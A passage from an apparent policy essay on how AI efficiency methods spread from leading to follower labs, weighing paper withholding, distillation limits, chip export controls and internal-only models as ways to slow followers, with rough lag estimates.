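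These agents are also relatively cheap to run. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A university group or small company goes from having no capable agent to having several, which is a bigger gain than OpenAI gets from the same methods.

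AI agents may help most with copying published methods, because this is mainly engineering whose results a lab can check, the kind of work agents do best. But in Epoch AI's test, Fable 5 could not match a published training method even with the paper's text, so followers can't yet leave this work entirely to agents. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips can also test far fewer of its agents' ideas, even if generating them costs little.

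Published efficiency methods therefore seem to help followers most with work that leaders could already do, and leaders most at the frontier, where compute and unreleased models matter more. The methods probably don't widen the gap between them much, unless their benefits grow with scale as the Transformer's did. If the gap does widen, the more likely cause is that followers lack access to the leaders' compute and unreleased models.

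### What would slow the spread

A leading lab or government that wants to slow followers can restrict papers, distillation, chips or access to the best models. As a rough estimate from the lag formula, a follower that loses half its effective compute falls about three months further behind if effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

| Measure | What it slows most | What followers can still do |
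|---|---|---|
| Withholding papers | Adoption of new methods | Discover them independently, hire people, use other labs' papers |
| Limiting distillation | Post-training in new fields | Make their own data, use open models as teachers |
| Restricting chips | Experiments, large training runs, running many agents | Use old stocks, rent chips abroad, buy domestic ones |
| Keeping models internal | Distillation, reconstruction and access to the best agents | Improve open models with their own research |

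American leaders would probably gain the least from withholding papers, because they already publish few details of their best models. Most of the open methods that followers rely on now come from other followers. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all stopped publishing, each would have to find more methods on its own, and the leaders would lose a free source of ideas. A follower that missed a full year's threefold improvement would fall about five months further behind, but the real loss would be smaller because it would discover some of the methods itself.

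Limits on distillation act faster, since a lab can ban accounts that distill its models as soon as it finds them. If distillation is worth a factor of three to a follower, losing it would also set the follower back about five months. This would mostly be a one-time delay, because the follower could build up its own data and reinforcement learning. It could also learn from open-weight models, which their developers can't take back. Limits on distillation do little to stop efficiency methods from spreading, because a model's answers don't reveal those methods.

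Chip restrictions affect more of a follower's work than the other measures do. They limit training, experiments and the number of research agents that a lab can run on open weights. If a restriction cut the follower's yearly growth in compute from fourfold to twofold while the leader kept its pace, the follower would fall another three months behind each year. None of the other measures causes a loss that accumulates so predictably.

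The main weakness of chip restrictions is delay. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim write that the first American rules, in October 2022, still allowed sales of the H800, which matched the restricted H100's performance. The government noticed the problem within a month but took a year to ban the chip. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released the model more than a year after the ban. The company had also acquired 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before any controls began.

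Some critics think the chip restrictions backfired by forcing Chinese labs to become efficient. Lin and Heim, who want stricter controls, reply that all labs try to save compute, and that if scarcity produced the best research, small start-ups would lead the field. Their reply shows that scarcity isn't enough for success, but it could still have led DeepSeek to methods that richer labs had neglected. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has called the embargo on advanced chips the company's main constraint, which suggests that the shortage hurt the company more than it helped.

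Epoch AI doesn't expect the gap between Chinese and American labs to narrow much within two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of producing more chips in China. Smuggling chips and renting foreign ones help Chinese labs narrow the gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, partly because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

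Keeping the best models internal would cut off distillation and reconstruction, and only the leader could use those models as research agents. Followers could still share methods with one another, and a state or competitor could still try to steal the weights. Withholding models would also distort measurements of the gap, because followers would appear to catch up in every index of public models while the true gap grew.

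The leader loses more on this measure than on the other three. Once open-weight models overtook the newest closed model on sale, customers would have less reason to pay a premium for it. Followers would win some of that business and could spend the revenue on the chips they lack.
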